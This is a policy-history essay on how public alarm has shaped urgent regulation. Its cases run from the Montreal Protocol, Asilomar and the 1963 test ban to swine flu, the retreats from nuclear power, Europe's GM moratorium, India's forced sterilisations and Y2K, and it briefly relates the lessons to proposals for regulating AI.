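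Public interest then faded. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimates of the eventual ozone loss from over 10% to between 2% and 4%. The Reagan administration did not want to extend the ban, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam offset the fall in sprays. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits.

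Two months later, British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause. But a "hole" was much easier to picture than a gradual decline, and Maxwell and Briscoe call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one".

In September 1986 DuPont changed its position and publicly supported an international limit on CFC emissions. It still denied any immediate danger, but it accepted that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth in emissions. It also said that companies could produce substitutes in volume within about five years if they had a reason to. This removed one of the strongest objections to a treaty.

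The Montreal Protocol followed a year later. It froze use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20% and another 30%, which would halve use by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply.

The Montreal Protocol's most important provision was probably the one for revision. Scientists had to review the evidence at least every four years, and members could then tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote. The tighter cuts bound every member without further ratification, although adding a new chemical did require it. The treaty could therefore work even if the cuts agreed in 1987 were too small, as long as members were willing to tighten them later.

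Governments soon had to strengthen the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs. Within weeks of the signing, measurements from aircraft strongly linked chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole, and in March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was also falling over the northern hemisphere. Days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. An environmental lawyer told the Los Angeles Times in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all." In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

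#### Why did DuPont change its mind?

DuPont maintained that it had simply followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think its commercial interests mattered at least as much. CFCs had become cheap commodities, and DuPont had been unable to raise their real price for over a decade. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and fewer competitors to be able to make them. Nobody would buy the substitutes while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Customers would hardly notice the increase, because the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

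Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise objects to histories in which governments set a standard and companies adapt, because companies' technical choices also shaped what governments could agree on. But the technology alone was not enough, since DuPont had found several possible substitutes by 1980 and dropped the research when the threat of regulation passed.

Accounts of DuPont's conduct also conflict. Smith (1998) says it lobbied for faster and deeper cuts between 1986 and 1988. A Greenpeace case study, *Du Pont*, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". These accounts can both be partly right, since DuPont wanted limits that also bound its European rivals and feared stricter limits that applied only to American companies. But it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while American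 regulators wanted ten, so Smith's description fits the period after March 1988 better than the years before.

Accounts of the ozone talks also differ on the effect of public alarm. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the talks relied on global models and set the Antarctic hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that fear of the hole drove the whole process. The second view seems more likely, because something negotiators leave out of their calculations can still influence the ministers who instruct them.

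#### What has happened to the ozone?

The ozone hole's size in any one year depends heavily on the weather. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 hole the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NASA scientist Paul Newman, quoted by the US atmospheric agency, NOAA (2026), estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. That is roughly 10% to 20% of its average size of 9.6 million square miles (own calculation).

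Newman and his colleagues had earlier simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the planet's ozone would be gone by 2065. Governments or companies might still have acted later without the treaty, so the simulation shows how large the danger was but not exactly how much the treaty achieved.

Full recovery will take decades because CFCs last so long in the air. Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026) relays an estimate that Antarctic ozone could return to its 1980 level in the 2060s, while The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories turn into other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that leaks of these chemicals, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to ten years.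 The reviews that the treaty requires continue, and the next full one is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The best criticism of the treaty is that the substitutes for CFCs were harmful too. The first generation also damaged the ozone layer, though much less, and the second consists largely of powerful greenhouse gases. Governments added limits on those gases to the treaty only in 2016. But CFCs also trap heat, and replacing them has slowed global warming considerably, even after counting the warming their substitutes cause.

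### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer genes from person to person. Berg could not rule this out, so he postponed the experiment.

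In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on inserting genes from animal viruses into bacteria. They acknowledged that they had no evidence anyone had been harmed. Their moratorium had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows scientists kept to it. Only a limited number of laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on public grants.

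About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions where the possible danger was greater. The physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, came from laboratories that already handled dangerous germs. There were also biological precautions, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They advised scientists not to do the most dangerous experiments.

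The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and a university that ignored them could lose its grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though most followed them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills that would have applied rules to everyone, but none became law.

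The public became alarmed mainly after the scientists had acted. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents to investigate. After months of testimony, the residents recommended allowing the work with a few extra safeguards, which the council made law in February 1977. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the law evidently did not drive the field away.

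Over the next few years, researchers tested the danger and found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. NIH scientists also gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began loosening the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to the lowest levels of containment.

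#### Was the caution wise?

The feared epidemic never came. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it and campaigned against the guidelines. He thought scientists had frightened the public about an imaginary danger. The rules delayed some research, especially on tumour viruses. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make insulin with bacteria had to take its work to a British military laboratory because it could not find a suitable one in the United States.

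Decades of experiments under looser rules strongly suggest that the danger was always very small, so the precautions probably prevented little harm. But Berg and his colleagues did not know this in 1974, so we can't judge their decision only by how things turned out. A serious accident would have been irreversible, while the pause lasted seven months for most of the affected work, and scientists could expect to learn a lot from a few years of tests. Patients seem to have lost little, since the company Genentech announced bacterial human insulin in 1978, two years after the guidelines, and it went on sale in 1982. Genentech had made the gene chemically, which the rules restricted less than copying human DNA.

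The pause therefore looks wise. The strictest rules of 1976 are harder to defend, but the NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated, which limited the harm they did.

Historians disagree more about who benefited. Berg considered Asilomar a success for openness that earned the public's trust. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge board, criticised the scientists for treating the matter as a technical problem of containment. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that they did so partly to keep control of their field, and that competition and commercial pressure later helped loosen the rules. But the tests with mice and gut bacteria were real evidence, so commercial pressure cannot fully explain why the rules were loosened.

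### Nuclear fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose 23 crew members developed radiation sickness. One of them died that September. Japanese campaigners collected more than 30 million signatures against nuclear weapons, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

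Scientists knew that fallout contained strontium-90, which the body stores in bones as if it were calcium, but they disagreed about whether such small doses were harmful. Researchers in St Louis made the danger easy to grasp by collecting baby teeth and showing that the strontium-90 in them had risen steeply with the nuclear tests. By 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling had gathered over 9,000 scientists' signatures on a petition to stop testing.

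The average dose was small, but a small risk to each person can still justify a rule when billions are exposed. A UN scientific committee later estimated that fallout exposure peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts a year, about 5% of what people get from natural sources. If cancer risk stays proportional to dose at low levels, which scientists still dispute, that year's exposure across 3.2 billion people would eventually cause about 18,000 cancer deaths (own calculation).

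American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, and all three countries stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. The main obstacle to a complete ban was verification. From a distance, a small underground test could look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspections on Soviet soil, which the Soviets regarded as spying. Tests in the atmosphere were much easier to detect from abroad. By August 1962 the Americans and British had proposed a draft treaty that covered the atmosphere, space and the oceans and needed no inspectors.

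Two months later, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Important messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which closely followed the earlier draft. In the treaty's preamble, the three governments said they wanted to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances".

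Fallout then dropped quickly. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, since neither had signed, but the three countries that had produced most of the fallout kept to the treaty. The average yearly dose eventually fell to about a twentieth of its peak.

The treaty worked as a public health measure but did little to slow the arms race. To win over his generals and the Senate, Kennedy promised an energetic programme of underground testing, and the United States carried out more than twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. The world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled, from about 34,000 in 1963 to about 70,000 in 1986.

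Some historians think the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty made further arms control harder. Robert Divine's *Blowing on the Wind* (1978) shows how closely public concern had followed fallout, and Paul Boyer later described how activism against nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963. Once the tests were underground, people no longer had to worry about strontium in their children's milk. Détente and the Vietnam War also drew attention away from nuclear weapons, so the treaty was only one cause of the decline.

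Historians also disagree about what produced the treaty. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives much of the credit to the worldwide protest movement, which made testing politically damaging for nearly a decade. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats the ban mainly as part of a settlement between the great powers that would keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. Kennedy also hoped the ban would hinder China's efforts to build a bomb.

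The timing suggests that public alarm was not enough. People had feared fallout for nine years, but both sides signed only after the Cuban crisis. Yet great-power politics alone would not explain why they chose a treaty that stopped fallout but allowed testing to continue. Alarm seems to have kept the proposal under discussion and influenced what it covered, while the crisis gave leaders a reason to sign. Kennedy still had to persuade the public, since early letters to Congress were heavily against the treaty. He appealed to fears for children's health in a televised address, and by September polls showed about 80% in favour. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Governments did not finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

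## When has alarm led to harmful or wasteful measures?

Governments can also do damage when they respond to an alarm. Four examples are the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, the retreat from nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, Europe's block on genetically modified crops, and India's mass sterilisations of the 1970s. In the first three, officials had a milder option that would probably have kept much of the protection. In India, a government that had already suspended civil liberties used fear of overpopulation to excuse coercion, so alarm only partly explains the sterilisations.

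### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 a respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, and one recruit died. In February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught a flu virus that normally infects pigs. It resembled the 1918 flu virus, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had been infected. But investigators found no sign that the virus was spreading between people outside the base.

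When the CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, according to *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg's 1978 report for the next health secretary. Nobody gave a number aloud. Few expected a disease as severe as that of 1918, partly because doctors now had antibiotics. If the chance of a pandemic was 2% and the chance that it would be severe was also 2%, the chance of a severe pandemic was one in 2,500 (own calculation). These doubts disappeared as the advice moved up through the government.

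| Date in March 1976 | Who | How they described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | CDC's advisers, privately | 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic, probably milder than 1918 |
| 13th | David Sencer, director of the CDC | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15th | David Mathews, health secretary | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24th | President Ford | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic, of unknown severity |

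Thirty years later, Sencer and the programme's manager, Millar, defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They blamed a member of Mathews's staff for raising fears of a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and said the CDC had deliberately played down the comparison. That claim is hard to accept, because the second fact in Sencer's own memo was the 1918 death toll.

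The vaccine makers needed an answer within two weeks because they grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and, having just finished the next season's supply, would soon slaughter the roosters. This deadline applied only to making the vaccine, but in his memo Sencer called the situation "go or no go" and treated making the vaccine and giving it to 213 million people within three months as a single decision. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

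Sencer did not want to wait because vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity, whereas flu makes people ill within days, and air travellers could carry it across the country before clinics were ready. A colleague had also warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. His memo then left the White House little choice. One participant called it "a gun to our head", because someone would have leaked it if Ford had refused. Ford asked a room of experts for objections, heard none, and announced a $135 million programme to vaccinate every American. He later said he preferred to "gamble on the side of caution".

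A rough calculation suggests that this gamble was reasonable in March and much less so by October. Suppose the vaccine could save 50,000 lives in a pandemic but would kill one in every two million people who received it, the rate the CDC's data later suggested. Vaccinating 200 million people would then cause about 100 deaths and, with a 2% chance of a pandemic, save 1,000 lives on average. Waiting for a second outbreak would be better only if vaccinating later could still save more than about 90% of the lives, so Sencer was right to worry about delay. But if the chance of a pandemic fell below about 0.2%, vaccinating people in advance would kill more people than it saved (own calculation). By October the Southern Hemisphere had been through its winter and nobody had found another outbreak. The danger had probably shrunk a great deal, but officials had never agreed what evidence would make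 them stop.

In "Reflections", the closing chapter of their report, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have made the vaccine immediately but set a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sceptical state officials told them that the states could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months if the virus had reappeared. Nobody tested this claim, and two months might have been too slow. The tools for slowing AI that "Pacing the Frontier" asks for could also come into use too late if officials did not recognise the trigger in time.

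#### What the programme cost

The first problem was that insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, so in August Congress made the federal government responsible for defending injury claims. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. A CDC official then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after a vaccination. The CDC had expected such coincidences but had not warned the public about them.

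The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December. The government stopped vaccinating that day because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) found 1,098 cases that autumn and winter, including 532 people who had recently been vaccinated. It estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, so the vaccine probably caused about 400 cases (own calculation). The link may not hold for other flu vaccines, since studies of later ones have conflicted, according to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*. People filed almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits against the government, according to GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the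 Swine Flu Program*.

Sencer and Millar reply that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. They point out that the programme cost less than $500 million in 2005 dollars, and that the risk from the vaccine would have looked trivial if the virus had spread. Neustadt and Fineberg credit the programme with reaching twice as many people as any earlier flu campaign, and with a new monitoring system that caught the side effect. These are good reasons for having made the vaccine, but weaker ones for having given it to healthy people when there was no outbreak. Sencer and Millar themselves accept that this decision is open to serious question.

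### American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose of about 0.01 millisieverts, less than 1% of what most people get from natural sources in a year. A commission appointed by President Carter concluded that the main effect on health was mental stress.

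After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. They then required better training, clearer control rooms and evacuation plans, and companies had to redesign half-built plants. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that reactors under construction at the time of the accident cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. But costs had already roughly tripled for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident.

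The Three Mile Island accident also gets too much blame for cancelled plants. It deepened a decline that had already begun. Utilities had dropped dozens of orders before 1979 because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island is a clearer example of waste caused by alarm. Its owner finished it in the 1980s for about $6 billion. The new rules required an evacuation plan, but the county and state governments refused to take part because they believed a safe evacuation of Long Island was impossible. The plant ran only low-power tests before its owner agreed in 1989 to close it. The objection was reasonable, but officials could have raised it before the company spent most of the money.

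The alarm seems to have produced some useful rules along with the expensive ones. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the operators at Three Mile Island had never learned of it. After the accident, the industry founded an institute to inspect plants and share such lessons. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s. Better training and management probably account for much of this improvement.

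### Germany after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down. That summer parliament decided to close eight of the country's 17 reactors permanently and the rest by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

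In 2002, well before Fukushima, a German government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident. The alarm therefore led the government to cancel this unpopular extension and close the older reactors sooner.

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from burning more fossil fuel shortened people's lives. They used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the closed reactors had kept operating. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

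Many accounts still repeat higher figures from an early draft, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019). The draft put the cost at about $12 billion a year, and Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes its estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. The published cost is lower, so that death toll may also be too high. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths by keeping its reactors, or just under 500 a year over twelve years (own calculation).

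Supporters of the phase-out object to the comparison behind all these figures. They say that renewables replaced the reactors, because German wind and solar output grew by more than the lost nuclear output. The economists answer that the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open. This is convincing if renewables would have grown as fast anyway, but if the phase-out persuaded Germans to pay for more wind and solar power, the estimates are too high.

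The best defence of Merkel's decision is that it removed a small chance of a disaster in a densely populated country. Fukushima gives a rough idea of what that protection was worth. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen, or about €180 billion. At €3 billion a year, the phase-out would pay for itself only if it prevented an accident that expensive every 60 years. At €8 billion a year, it would have to prevent one about every 22 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two disasters on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have one about every 430 years (own calculation). An accident near a German city might cost more than Fukushima, but it would have to cost several times as much to change the result.

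The obvious alternative was to close both coal and nuclear plants, but coal first. Merkel had political reasons not to do this. Two weeks after the accident, her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg to a coalition led by the Greens. Voters could picture a meltdown more easily than deaths from slightly more coal smoke, whose victims nobody could name.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

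Genetically modified (GM) soybeans from the United States first reached Europe in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef. Ministers had spent years telling the public the beef was safe. When regulators then said GM food was safe, many Europeans didn't believe them.

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in October 1998, although no law required it to. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until there were new rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved a type of GM sweetcorn for import in May 2004. After complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused "undue delay",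 but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

Other bodies did examine safety. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about food in 2016. The environmental effects are more mixed. British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in conventional fields, but more in fields of GM maize. The difference came from the weedkillers farmers used with each crop. This is a good reason to assess each crop separately, but not to stop all approvals.

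European farmers lost some income, though it is hard to say how much. Klümper and Qaim combined 147 studies from around the world in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014). On average, GM crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. The gains were largest in developing countries, where farmers had fewer other ways to control pests, so Europe's gains would have been smaller.

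The moratorium may have done more harm outside Europe. In 2002, while nearly three million Zambians needed food aid, their government refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison. Officials also feared that farmers would plant the grain and that Europe would then reject Zambia's exports. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European aid agencies, campaigners and importers discouraged African governments from using the technology. His argument is plausible, but Zambia's government made the decision, and several neighbouring countries accepted the same maize after it was milled to prevent planting. Zambia eventually received other grain, and nobody has established how many people died because of the refusal, if any did.

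Estimates for golden rice are even less certain. Scientists engineered this rice to provide vitamin A, which many poor children lack. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated in 2014 that delays in approving it had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade. But Stone and Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was late mainly because breeders had not yet produced varieties that yielded well enough for farmers. If they are right, faster approval would have saved far fewer years of healthy life than the 2014 estimate suggests.

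Defenders of the moratorium can say that it was temporary and ended when governments got the rules they had asked for, and that consumers had good reason to want labels after being misled about beef. But European governments could have introduced the labels while continuing to approve crops one by one. The delay also failed to win the public over. More than twenty years later, European farmers grow only one kind of GM crop, a maize planted mostly in Spain, while the EU imports millions of tonnes of GM soy a year for animal feed.

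### Population alarm and India's Emergency

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. A year earlier, William and Paul Paddock had argued in *Famine 1975!* that the United States should stop sending food to countries it could not save, including India. These fears had some basis, since India had suffered two severe droughts in the mid-1960s and depended on American grain. But Indian farmers were already planting new high-yielding wheat, and the harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. There were deadly famines in the 1970s, including one in Bangladesh, but they killed far fewer people than Ehrlich had predicted.

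Foreign governments and foundations acted on the alarm. President Lyndon Johnson released food aid to India a little at a time, partly to press its government to do more about agriculture and birth control. The World Bank, the United Nations and the Swedish government helped pay for India's family planning programme, which India had started itself in 1952. By the early 1970s, India was paying millions of people to be sterilised.

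The Emergency began for a different reason, a court ruling in June 1975 that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken election law and must leave parliament. She declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, then made sterilisation and slum clearance two of his main causes. In April 1976 the government raised payments for sterilisation and allowed states to make it compulsory. No state put a compulsory law into effect, but officials coerced people by giving teachers and civil servants quotas of people to bring in, and by withholding pay, ration cards and licences from those who refused. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar, near Delhi, and took away hundreds of men to be sterilised.

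Doctors in India sterilised about 8.3 million people in the year to March 1977, three times as many as the year before. A commission set up by the next government counted 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised. Both figures are probably too low, since many victims were poor and had little reason to trust an official inquiry.

Fear of overpopulation gave officials a respectable reason for what they did and kept foreign donors supportive, though it did not cause the dictatorship. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited in November 1976 and praised the government's determination. The same fear had existed for years without leading to coercion on this scale, because courts, newspapers and elections had limited what officials could do. When Gandhi allowed an election in March 1977, her party lost every seat in Uttar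 Pradesh, the largest state and one of those where the campaign had been harshest.

Karan Singh, the health minister, offered the best defence of the policy. In 1974 he had helped popularise the slogan that development is the best contraceptive, but by 1976 his ministry argued that India could not wait for education and economic growth to lower birth rates. Kerala was already showing otherwise. Most women in the state could read and had access to clinics, and the average number of children per woman fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in *Population: Delusion and Reality* (1994) that China's average fell only from 2.8 to 2.0 over the same period, despite its compulsory one-child policy.

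The coercion also damaged family planning. Vasectomies had made up most of the operations during the Emergency, but afterwards men avoided them and later governments were afraid to promote them. Since then, almost all sterilisations in India have been done on women, for whom the operation is riskier.

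## What separates sound urgent rules from bad ones?

Urgent rules seem to work better when the proposal existed before the crisis, when it addresses the real cause of the danger, and when officials can change it as they learn more. The evidence comes mostly from case studies, which can suggest good features but can't show how often rules with them succeed. By these criteria, mandatory audits of AI companies and a waiting period between models look better than a pause. But governments have usually learned to regulate by living through disasters, which they couldn't do with an extinction.

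### Why is the record so hard to read?

Thalidomide and swine flu are well known mostly because something dramatic happened. Historians seldom study alarms that led to dull but adequate rules, or that officials rightly ignored, so we can't use the famous cases to estimate how often urgent rules succeed. Whether a rule prevents a disaster or guards against an imaginary danger, no disaster occurs. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what would have happened without the rule.

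The Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is a good example. Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing only the last two digits of years, so in January 2000 a computer might treat the date as 1900. Many experts feared that essential systems would fail at the same time. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that the United States spent $100 billion on the problem, or about $360 per American (own calculation). Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* gives worldwide estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion. Nothing very serious happened, though some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time. The Senate committee concluded that the effort had been necessary.

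*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, would have repaired the few systems whose failure would be dangerous and fixed the others if they broke. Italy did something like this. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians mostly repaired only critical systems. That September, the Senate committee warned of possible breakdowns in Italy, China and Russia (Los Angeles Times, *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*), but none of the three countries had a major failure.

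Defenders of the spending have several explanations. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that large companies in Italy and Spain did prepare, even though their governments were less active in public. Late starters could also copy methods that Americans had paid to develop. Both points are plausible, but Quiggin replies that Australia could then also have waited and copied those methods. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, thought many people abroad were too embarrassed to report problems. Embarrassment might have hidden small faults, but it is unlikely to have hidden a national blackout.

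Quiggin also thinks officials had enough evidence by mid-1999 to do less. The consulting firm Gartner expected about 35% of failures to occur in 1999, because many financial systems process future dates, and roughly twice as many to occur in 2000. No critical system was known to have failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This was a good but not conclusive reason to cut back. If such failures are independent, seeing none in 1999 is still compatible with an expected three that year, and so with about six in 2000 (own calculation). The performance of accounting software was also weak evidence about machinery that would not process the new date until midnight on New Year's Eve. Reassuring results about the chips in such machinery came only in the last months of 1999, when analysts predicted a failure rate of 0.001%. Earlier forecasts had been at least 2,000 times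 higher.

Private companies also spent heavily on Y2K. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Congressman Stephen Horn took this as proof that the federal spending was sensible, since boards of directors would not waste hundreds of millions of dollars. But directors had the same reason as officials to overspend. Spending too little risked blame and a lawsuit, and a manager who spent too much could still claim credit when nothing broke.

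Repairing critical systems for Y2K was probably worthwhile, but checking almost everything else probably wasn't. It is hard to be more certain because hardly anyone evaluated the work afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its official report on the effort was 17 pages long. Governments could have learned much more by leaving unrepaired a random sample of systems whose failure would do no harm, and counting how many failed.

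### What have studies of crisis laws found?

In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) drew together *Policy Shock*, a book of case studies on how the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. They mostly chose crises that had been followed by new rules, so the book can help explain how crises change rules but not how often. They suggest that Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings changed little. They also note that the US acid rain programme of 1990 came about without a crisis.

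*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), an earlier presentation of the project, distinguished significant changes from cosmetic ones. Significant change was more likely if officials had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked, if the harm was severe and had obvious villains and victims, and if people felt the same thing could happen to them. A series of similar crises also helped, partly because officials could refine their ideas. The process often took a decade or more. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act within two years, but regulators were still writing some of the rules it required more than ten years later.

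A significant change can still be a bad one. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Yale law professor Roberta Romano describes an "Iron Law" of American financial regulation, in which Congress legislates in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, and so adopts ready-made solutions that often don't suit the problem. Markets then change in unforeseen ways, and the law's flaws are hard to correct because the American system makes laws difficult to amend.

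Her best-known example is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In a 2005 article, she compared four of its requirements with existing research. One barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audited. Most of the 25 studies she reviewed on this subject found no sign that such services made audits worse.

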